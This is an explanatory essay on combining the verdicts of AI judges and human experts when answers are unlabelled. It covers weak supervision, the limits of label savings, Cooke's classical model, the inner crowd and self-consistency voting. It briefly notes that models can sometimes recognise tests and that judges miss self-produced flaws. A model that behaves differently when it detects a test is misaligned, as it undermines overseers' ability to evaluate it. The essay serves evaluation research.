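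The mistake grows when someone uses the estimates to combine votes. When three independent judges, each 90% accurate, agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. But if the shared errors actually occur because about one change in ten misleads all three judges, a unanimous verdict is right only 86% of the time.

If only some of the judges share errors, the method can rank them in the wrong order. For example, two models from the same family might each be right 70% of the time and agree with each other on 82% of changes, while an unrelated judge is right 80% of the time. The method would estimate the accuracy of the two related models at 90% and that of the unrelated judge at 65%. The log-odds formula would then give the related pair a combined weight of 4.4 and the unrelated judge, the most accurate of the three, a weight of 0.6. The method underestimates this judge because its independence,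 which made it worth adding, also makes it agree less often with the other two.

Collecting more unlabelled changes reduces sampling error in the averages, but not the error from dependencies that the model leaves out. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) analyses the two separately. Adding a fourth judge makes some shared errors detectable. If the judges err independently, M₁₂ × M₃₄, M₁₃ × M₂₄ and M₁₄ × M₂₃ are equal, because each is the product of all four advantages. Unequal values therefore show that some judges share errors. But if all four judges are equally accurate and every pair shares errors to the same degree, all the Ms are equal, so the three products are too and the test doesn't detect the shared errors.

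Fu and colleagues let the user specify which sources depend on one another, and their method avoids putting those sources in the same trio. This can work in their setting. To find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news, an analyst might combine a face-recognition network with a search for his name in the captions, and there is little reason for the two to fail on the same frames. But a panel of language models trained on overlapping text may not contain three mutually independent judges, and the user may not know which ones depend on which.

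Even when errors are independent, agreement data can't establish whether the majority tends to be right or wrong. Reversing the sign of every advantage leaves all the products unchanged, so judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. If the judges are usually wrong, the method gives the most weight to the judge that is wrong most often. Peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps predict other judges' answers, also relies on agreement without ground truth.

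The assumption that judges are better than random can fail in practice. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write many small programs to check whether a room plan or poster matched its description. They combined the programs' votes with Weaver, a weak-supervision method for model judges. Weaver failed when they used only its own filter, which removes judges that vote almost the same way on everything. It worked after they also tested the programs on about ten labelled layouts and discarded the poor ones.

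A few labels are often enough to tell whether a judge is mostly right or mostly wrong. A judge with 90% accuracy is 81 times as likely to get two labelled items right as a judge with 10% accuracy. Detecting shared errors takes many more labels, since distinguishing an 80% judge from a 90% judge requires roughly a hundred. In both cases, the labels must come from the kind of change in question.

### How many labels a judge can save

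If labels are unavoidable, a judge might reduce how many are needed. Developers often want to know what share of a model's outputs are good, and a judge can assess thousands of outputs while people label a few hundred. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled outputs it passes 84%, but only 78% are actually good. The judge overestimates the share by about 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 79%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. An improved version scales the correction according to how informative the judge is.

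Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many labels such a correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, n labels give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge, and no other unbiased estimate does better. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good. Under those conditions, a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, so a developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500.

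The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores on items drawn at random, and it does not model how the judge's verdicts depend on the content of each item. Comparing the judge's rate of agreement with the model's rate of success makes sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. On yes-or-no questions where the judge answers for itself, these rates are the judge's accuracy and the model's accuracy.

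An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 90 of every 100 outputs are good, and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge is most useful if its ten mistakes are all good outputs that it wrongly flags. It then flags 20 outputs, half of them bad, and the 80 it passes are all good. The variance is 0.25 among the flagged outputs and zero among the rest, so the average remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge it would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels without it. If the model improves until only a small share x of its outputs are bad, and the judge's error rate also falls to x, the judge reduces the variance from about x to about x/2, and the factor approaches 2 as x shrinks.

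The general argument is similar. Each verdict implies a probability, y, that the output is good. The variance the verdicts leave unexplained is the average of y(1 − y). Someone who guessed "good" with probability y would be wrong 2y(1 − y) of the time on average, which is twice the unexplained variance. Dorner and colleagues show that under their conditions these guesses are wrong at least as often as the model's outputs are bad. If the share of good outputs is b, the unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The original variance was b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains, which is never less than half.

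The best case needs a judge whose mistakes are all false alarms. A judge that shares the model's errors is much less useful. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge with 80% accuracy makes all of the model's mistakes plus some of its own. The judge approves answers that match its own, so it approves all of the model's wrong answers and rejects only correct ones. By the formula in Dorner and colleagues, this judge makes each label worth about 1.01 labels without the judge. The factor cannot exceed 1.125 for any judge of this kind.

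Such a judge also ranks models backwards. It gives the 90% model a score of 90% by marking as correct the 80% of questions that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. A better model that corrected half of those shared mistakes would be 95% accurate, but the judge would score it at 85%. Real models don't share errors this completely. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the questions in a general-knowledge test right, to rank ten leading models of mid-2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

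A judge can also agree with ground truth at a high rate without reducing the number of labels a developer needs. If 95% of outputs are good and a judge passes 95% of all outputs at random, it agrees with ground truth 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate matches the true share of good outputs. But its verdicts are unrelated to the quality of any output, so the developer would need as many labels to confirm that share as to measure it directly.

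Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real judges on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the factor still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on the relative accuracy of judge and model, so improvement in both would not by itself remove the limit.

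A more accurate judge can save more labels. If the judge makes a fraction f of the model's number of errors, the limit on this saving rises to a factor of 2/f. A judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle make each label worth up to twenty labels used without the judge. Such a judge could exist where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit applies only to estimating an average. A judge that saves few labels for that purpose may still find individual flaws that a person can confirm.

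### Estimates with bounded error rates

The labels in this method pay for knowledge of the judge's errors. Let θ be the share of outputs that are bad, t the share of bad outputs the judge flags, and u the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. The judge flags a share F = u + (t − u)θ of all outputs, and rearranging gives

θ = (F − u)/(t − u)

If t and u were known exactly and differed, enough verdicts from the judge would reveal θ without any further labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for large samples. With 100 labelled outputs, 10,000 with only the judge's verdict, and ρ² = 0.5, the most that Dorner and colleagues' conditions allow, the combined data are equivalent to about 198 labels if the error rates are unknown, but would be equivalent to 5,100 if they were known exactly.

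Nobody knows the rates exactly, but it may be possible to bound them. Suppose a judge flags 12% of outputs, catches between 70% and 90% of bad ones, and wrongly flags between 2% and 6% of good ones. The formula then gives a true failure rate between 7.1% and 14.7%. More verdicts from the same judge would measure the 12% more precisely but would not narrow that range.

Shen and colleagues build bounds of this kind into a statistical estimate. Their method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the data, considering only error rates within set bounds. The bounds could come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues instead derive them from the labelled outputs, using the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability given those labels. The bounds keep the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates when there are few labels, but they also bias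 it slightly, so a theorem about unbiased estimates does not apply to the method.

On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method had a modest advantage over existing ones, reducing the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for outputs it is more or less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. In the main experiments, the judge was much larger than the model it judged. Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged one with 7 billion, so the results don't show how well the method works when the judge is the weaker of the two.

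Wrong bounds on a judge's error rates cause a bias that more data can't remove, and when failures are rare, the bound on false alarms matters most. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and the judge flags 80% of those and 2.5% of the good ones. A developer who mistakes only the false-alarm rate, believing it is 2%, will calculate a failure rate of 1.6%. One who mistakes only the detection rate, believing the judge catches 70% of bad outputs, will calculate 1.15%.

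A larger error in the catch rate can be more dangerous, because it can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of planted flaws but only 20% of the flaws a frontier model produces itself, and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. If 5% of the model's outputs are flawed, the judge will flag 2.9% of all outputs. A developer who uses the 80% figure to correct for the judge's errors will conclude that only 1.2% are flawed.

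## Studies of people guessing repeatedly and of weighted expert panels

Averaging a single judge's repeated guesses helps only to the extent that the judge's errors are random, and weighting a panel's members unequally helps only if a good record on questions with known answers carries over to questions whose answers are unknown. Theory can't show how far either condition holds in practice, but psychologists and risk analysts have measured both in people.

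### Two guesses from one person

Psychologists call it the wisdom of the crowd when the average of many people's guesses beats a typical single guess, and the wisdom of the inner crowd when all the guesses come from one person. J. R. Stroop first showed the inner-crowd effect in the 1930s. His participants ranked identical-looking weights by heaviness, and some came back up to 50 times to rank the same set. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's rankings, according to Herzog and Hertwig's *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014). Nobody could recognise a weight from an earlier session, so one person's errors were as independent of each other as different people's errors. In every later comparison Herzog and Hertwig review, averaging improved accuracy more for real crowds than for inner crowds of the same size.

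Most questions draw on what a person believes, and beliefs persist from one guess to the next. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports that the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially after the three-week wait.

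Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, looked for a way to get a usefully different second guess without waiting. Averaging in a second guess can reduce the error even if that guess is much worse than the first, provided it errs in the opposite direction. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is 95. They had 101 students date 40 historical events. They then told 50 of the students to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and guess again. The others simply guessed again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% with the instruction and 0.3% without it. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%, so a deliberately contrary second guess seemed to help about half as much as another person's guess.

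White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original measure took each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students without the instruction repeated the same date 20% of the time, and each repetition counted as an improvement of zero, which pulled the median to zero for 29 of these 51 students. Students with the instruction almost never repeated a date. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years. Herzog and Hertwig replied in 2013, and in their 2014 review they still credit the instruction with larger gains.

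Later experiments also count against telling people to assume their first guess was wrong. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes work in which Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked some participants to decide whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. These participants made more extreme second guesses, and their averages were less accurate than those of people who just guessed twice. Herzog and Hertwig's instruction includes the same question. Averaging two of one's own guesses probably helps a little, but the case for telling people to assume they were wrong is weak.

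### A million guesses at a casino

The largest body of evidence comes from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many small objects filled a large transparent container, and the people with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

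Van Dolder and van den Assem measured error on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were enormous. In 2013, the mean squared error of these players' first guesses was 3.12, so a typical guess was too high or too low by a factor of almost six. The error was 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of each player's two guesses, the latter a factor of nearly five. By their formula, averaging the first guesses of two different players would have reduced the error to about 1.6, or a factor of three and a half.

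They then estimated that an unlimited number of guesses from one person would match the guesses of between 1.6 and 2.1 different people, depending on the year and the group of players. Some of that came from learning, since later guesses were better than earlier ones. With learning removed, the estimate fell to about 1.5.

This ceiling follows from splitting each guess's error into three parts: a bias μ that all players share, a personal bias that varies between players with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². Unlimited guesses by one person remove only the noise and leave a squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging T people also shrinks the personal biases, and leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

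T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data, the variance of personal biases was about twice that of the noise, which gives T = 1.5. The formula for T is equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's ceiling of 1/r, where r is the share of the variation that comes from personal bias, here two thirds.

Averaging two guesses by the same player helped more when the guesses were further apart in time. Guesses entered at the same moment had a correlation of more than 0.8, and averaging two of them gave a gain of about 17%. For guesses several weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and the gain about 30%. Players chose when to guess, so the delay may not explain all of the difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that even with unlimited delays, averaging unlimited guesses by one person would be at most as accurate as averaging one guess from each of two people. A delay lets a person forget their previous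 answer, but they will still misjudge the shape of the container in the same way.

The bias that all players share can be large. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was 86% too high. Using past results to correct it would have increased the error, because the crowd had guessed 19% too low in 2013 and 32% too low in 2014.

### What training does to the inner crowd

Fiechter and Kornell tested whether the inner crowd still helps people who are good at a task. They showed participants between 50 and 100 stars on a screen for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each participant made 60 estimates, ten for each of six quantities. In a second experiment, new participants first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer after each one.

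They fitted the curve a/t + b to the squared error of an average of t guesses, where a is the variance and b is the squared bias. They fitted it separately for averages of one person's guesses and averages across people. The square roots of the fitted values give the following typical errors, as percentages of the true number.

| Participants | One guess | Unlimited guesses, one person | Unlimited people |
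|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| With practice | 16% | 14% | 5% |

Practice made people far more accurate and consistent. The table's small gain from practised people averaging their own guesses is within the uncertainty of the fit, and the statistical test favoured no gain. Averaging the guesses of different practised people still helped a great deal.

The value of b across people measures the shared bias, and subtracting it from the value within a person leaves the personal bias. Practice cut the noise to about a tenth of its original level and the shared bias to about a fifteenth, but the personal bias only to two fifths. A practised participant therefore gave nearly the same answer each time, and the remaining error was mostly personal bias. Twelve practice rounds don't make anyone an expert in the usual sense, so the result may not extend to doctors or engineers.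 But it shows that consistency can improve faster than accuracy. When that happens, asking the same judge again becomes less useful as the judge gets better.

Nearly all these studies asked for numbers, and Herzog and Hertwig's 2014 review lists as an open question whether the benefit extends to non-numerical judgments. The one study they found on confidence judgments showed no benefit from averaging one person's repeated judgments.

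### How Cooke's method weights experts

The most heavily tested alternative to weighting several people's judgments equally is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for questions they cannot yet answer with data, including the risk from volcanoes, the spread of food-borne disease and the future of ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail.

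Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who gives 200, 500 and 900 for the number of flaws in a program thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 200, a 45% chance that it is between 200 and 500, a 45% chance that it is between 500 and 900, and a 5% chance that it is above 900. Some questions are calibration questions. The experts should not know the answers to these but should be able to give sensible ranges.

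The analyst then counts how many of the true answers fell into each of an expert's four intervals. With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1. If M is the number of questions, s the share of answers that fell into an interval and p the share that should have, the mismatch is

2M × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four intervals

For a well-calibrated expert, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance.

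Suppose the true answers to an expert's 20 questions fall evenly across the four ranges, five in each. Each s is 0.25, so the mismatch is 40 × (0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)) = 20.4, and the calibration score is 0.00014. Half of the true answers lie above the expert's middle estimates and half below, so the expert shows no sign of guessing too high or too low. But the expert is overconfident, because ranges that should contain the truth 18 times out of 20 contain it only 10 times.

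| How the 20 answers fell | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |

An expert could achieve good calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score penalises this by measuring how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over all plausible values. If these values run from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, and quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

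Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, divided by the sum of these products across the panel so that the weights add up to 1. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions. The panel's answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

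Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the product of the two. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 1.14, and a colleague whose answers fell 2, 8, 8, 2 has one of 0.55. Even without a cutoff, the overconfident expert would receive about 0.05% of their combined weight. In practice, the method often amounts to choosing one person. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies, and in 12 of them the pooled answer scored exactly the same as the best expert alone.

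Most experts do badly on this test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in later studies scored 0.05 or higher. Panels do much better, whether or not their experts are weighted equally. Hanea and Nane found that only 6.7% of 222 combined distributions from 74 studies scored below 0.05.

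The weights depend on each expert's own record and ignore shared errors. Hanea and Nane describe a study in which three experts tied for the best possible calibration score on 13 questions, and the method gave weight to all three. Their combined estimates scored worse than any of the three experts alone, and removing one expert restored the score. That expert's middle estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with those of one of the other two. Thirteen questions are too few to prove that the correlation caused the problem, but correlated judges would cause this kind of problem.

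### Performance weights against equal weights

Analysts consult experts when nobody can observe the answers to the target questions, so analysts can rarely check how well the weights worked on those questions. They usually set aside some calibration questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and compare performance-weighted and equally weighted panels on the questions they set aside. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions and averaged the results over every way of choosing that 80%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

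"Beat" here means having a higher product of calibration and information. Across the 49 studies, equal weights were better calibrated on the questions set aside, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights still had the higher product because their ranges were more informative, about twice as informative in Colson and Cooke's data. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of calibration as small, since scores within one panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful estimate, but someone setting a safety margin may prefer wider ranges that contain the truth more often.

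Performance weights can also be unreliable when they are based on too few calibration questions. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% to 40% of the questions to set the weights (two to four questions if there are ten), performance weights did better in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be luck. Even 13 questions can leave the weights unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

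Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, first asked whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions. He left out one calibration question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and tested the panel on the omitted question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same approach to more of the early studies and found a significant advantage across 28 studies in 2008, but no significant advantage across 40 in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009). They questioned whether the method justified the extra work of writing and evaluating calibration questions, although both kinds of panel clearly beat the best single expert.

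In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weights of the experts who did badly on it, and the panel is then tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, the other 20%. Both forecasts fit the record equally well, so the experts get equal weights and the panel gives heads 50%. If we leave out one tails, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The panel then gives a probability of only 32% to tails, the result it has to predict. Leaving out a heads does the same in reverse, so the performance-weighted panel does worse than an equally weighted one on every toss.

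The bias is real, though nobody has shown how much of the critics' result it explains. Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 questions each, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. This is better evidence than Clemen's 14 studies, but each panel supplied two of the comparisons, so they are less informative than 26 separate studies would be. Cooke also devised the weighting method and co-wrote the largest counts in its favour, which is a reason for caution. However, Colson and Cooke note that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from published ones and that nobody had checked their code against the standard software.

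Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which would make little difference if good and bad scores were luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck would produce two or three. They conclude that this also rules out equal weighting. That goes too far, because even if experts differ, a ten-question test may measure the differences so poorly that equal weights are still the safer choice.

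Performance weights probably improve panels like these, mainly by making their answers more precise. How much they help depends on whether the panel includes a good expert. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the weighted panel's score was on average 1.54 times that of the equally weighted panel when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, but only 1.14 times when no expert did.

### Using these results for models

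A model that answers in a fresh session has no memory of its previous answer, so sampling it repeatedly is like asking the casino players to guess again after an unlimited delay. This removes one source of error that fades in people only with time. But the human ceiling of about two people doesn't predict a model's ratio of noise to bias, so researchers have to measure that ratio for each model and kind of task. Fiechter and Kornell's results with practised participants suggest that the ratio could be low for models that training has made very consistent.

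Performance weights need calibration questions that resemble the target questions. Hanea and Nane call this one of the method's main assumptions and say the questions should be similar in both subject and format. They see no reason to expect that skill at one type of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Past figures for Salmonella infections in certain Dutch provinces make reasonable calibration questions if the target is the number of infections in those provinces, but they are a weaker match if the target is the number in the whole European Union.

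None of the validation studies tests this assumption, because both sides of the dispute used calibration questions both to set the weights and to score the panels. Success on the questions set aside for scoring shows only that an expert's record carries over to similar questions. A developer could weight models by how well they estimate the number of flaws in small programs that people have fully checked, but the models might rank differently on a 40,000-line change.

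Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions in the same field, with answers that will arrive soon after the experts respond. These suit models well because a good score on questions about the past may reflect memory of the training text, whereas a model cannot remember how many security fixes a new software release will need in the next three months. Such predictions are also harder to distinguish from real target questions, which matters because models can sometimes recognise tests. However, a developer who must approve a change by evening cannot wait for the answers.

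Another difficulty is that the classical model works with numerical ranges, while an overseer often wants a verdict of safe or unsafe. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities of separate outcomes, but analysts have rarely used it. Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more calibration questions to give reliable scores.

Weighting requires at least two judges. An expert's weight is their score divided by the panel's total, so a single expert above the cutoff always gets a weight of 1. Without a cutoff, even the overconfident expert with a calibration score of 0.00014 would receive full weight if no other expert were available. Adding samples from the same model doesn't solve this, because their scores will be similar in the long run and the weighted average will be almost the same as an ordinary one.

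With one judge, the calibration score can still be used to accept or reject it, for example with a pass mark of 0.05. However, passing a short test is weak evidence of good calibration. Suppose a judge's 90% ranges miss the truth on 4 questions out of 10, twice on each side, and the other six answers split evenly around its middle estimates. It passes with a score of 0.10. If it misses at the same rate on 20 questions, it fails with a score of 0.006. The method also cannot fix a judge that fails, because it changes only the experts' weights, not their answers. A developer could widen the judge's ranges until they contained the truth often enough on the calibration questions, but this would work on the real questions only if the two sets were alike.

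## Experiments on sampling one model many times

Several researchers have measured how much of a model's error is random, mostly by having models answer exam questions with known answers. The results also apply to judging, because a verdict is an answer, usually one of two options.

### The original method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They first showed the model some worked examples, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled many responses, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the reasoning varied, and took the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. They expected this to work because correct lines of reasoning all end at the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end at different answers.

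Drawing 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It raised accuracy by only 6.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. A weaker model that was guessing on a yes-or-no task about coin flips stayed at 50%.

The method was appealing partly because it needs no labels, further training or second model. But a program must be able to match and count the answers, so a long written review of a code change has to be reduced to a verdict or a score before voting.

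### Smaller gains on recent models

Voting among samples can fix few errors when a model is already nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Fifteen samples therefore gained 1.6 points for about fifteen times the computation, although this removed four fifths of the errors. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. Loo used only 250 questions for this model, so 0.4 points is a single question. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes the decline to the extra wrong answers, but the study used a second model, rather than a vote-counting program,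 to pick the most consistent answer, and that model may have caused the decline.

Voting can also achieve little even when many errors remain. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave eight models 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. Voting, over 20 samples for most models, raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered the share of answers that could seriously harm a patient from 9.4% to 9.1%. In about three quarters of the remaining harmful cases, the samples largely agreed on the dangerous answer.

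Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* took 64 samples from two small models on each problem in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some problems outweighed the more numerous losses. (Llama's results are less informative, since guessing would score 25%.) Knowing in advance how many samples to use on each problem could have raised Qwen's accuracy to as much as 48.6%. A rule that stopped sampling when the first eight answers mostly agreed reached 36.8%, no better than voting on every problem.

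### The same model with and without written reasoning

Recent models often write long reasoning before they answer, which could change how their errors vary across samples. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate this effect, because the two usually also differ in size and training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered the same questions in both modes, with the same prompts and sampling settings. Two other reasoning models and two models without reasoning were included for a wider comparison. Each of these eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

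To separate scattered errors from concentrated ones, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers, of which nₐ are the particular answer a, this collision index is

C = the sum over all wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1)/(n(n − 1))

Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong. If the five wrong samples all give the same answer, C is 1 and the wrong answer wins the vote. If they split two, two and one among three different answers, C is 0.2 and the right answer wins.

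The collision index was higher with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). These are the figures for the smaller model, along with the share of problems on which at most three of its eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
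| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

To test whether reasoning appears to concentrate errors only because it leaves just the hardest problems unsolved, Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all nine were in the same direction.

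On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed 25% of the errors a single sample makes, both with and without reasoning, even though the errors with reasoning were more concentrated, which should make voting less useful. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points without reasoning and 1.1 points with it, but the models without reasoning had about three times as many errors to correct. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 84.4% to 89.4% without reasoning and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without.

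Althoubi attributes this result to two opposite effects of reasoning. It makes wrong answers harder to outvote, but reasoning models are also mostly wrong on far fewer problems, an average of 14% compared with 37% for the other models. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time in reasoning models and 14.4% in the others. This difference fits the explanation, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

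Reasoning more often leads wrong samples to the same answer, which also makes agreement a weaker warning, since it can flag an error only when the wrong samples differ. A standard measure of a warning signal is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Switching reasoning on lowered agreement's score for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.80 on the other benchmarks. The larger model's scores fell too. Still, scores of 0.80 to 0.94 are well above chance, so the "never" in Althoubi's title is too strong. The decline also appeared only within the Qwen3 pairs, and all the models were much smaller than frontier models.

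### Errors that repeat on every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied "self-consistent" errors, where the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

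Detectors that rely on disagreement between samples struggle with self-consistent errors, which the model repeats from sample to sample. One of the best-known detectors, semantic entropy, groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting scattered errors but 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. It scored low on the latter because they show practically no spread, while some correct answers do, so it rates those correct answers as more doubtful than the errors.

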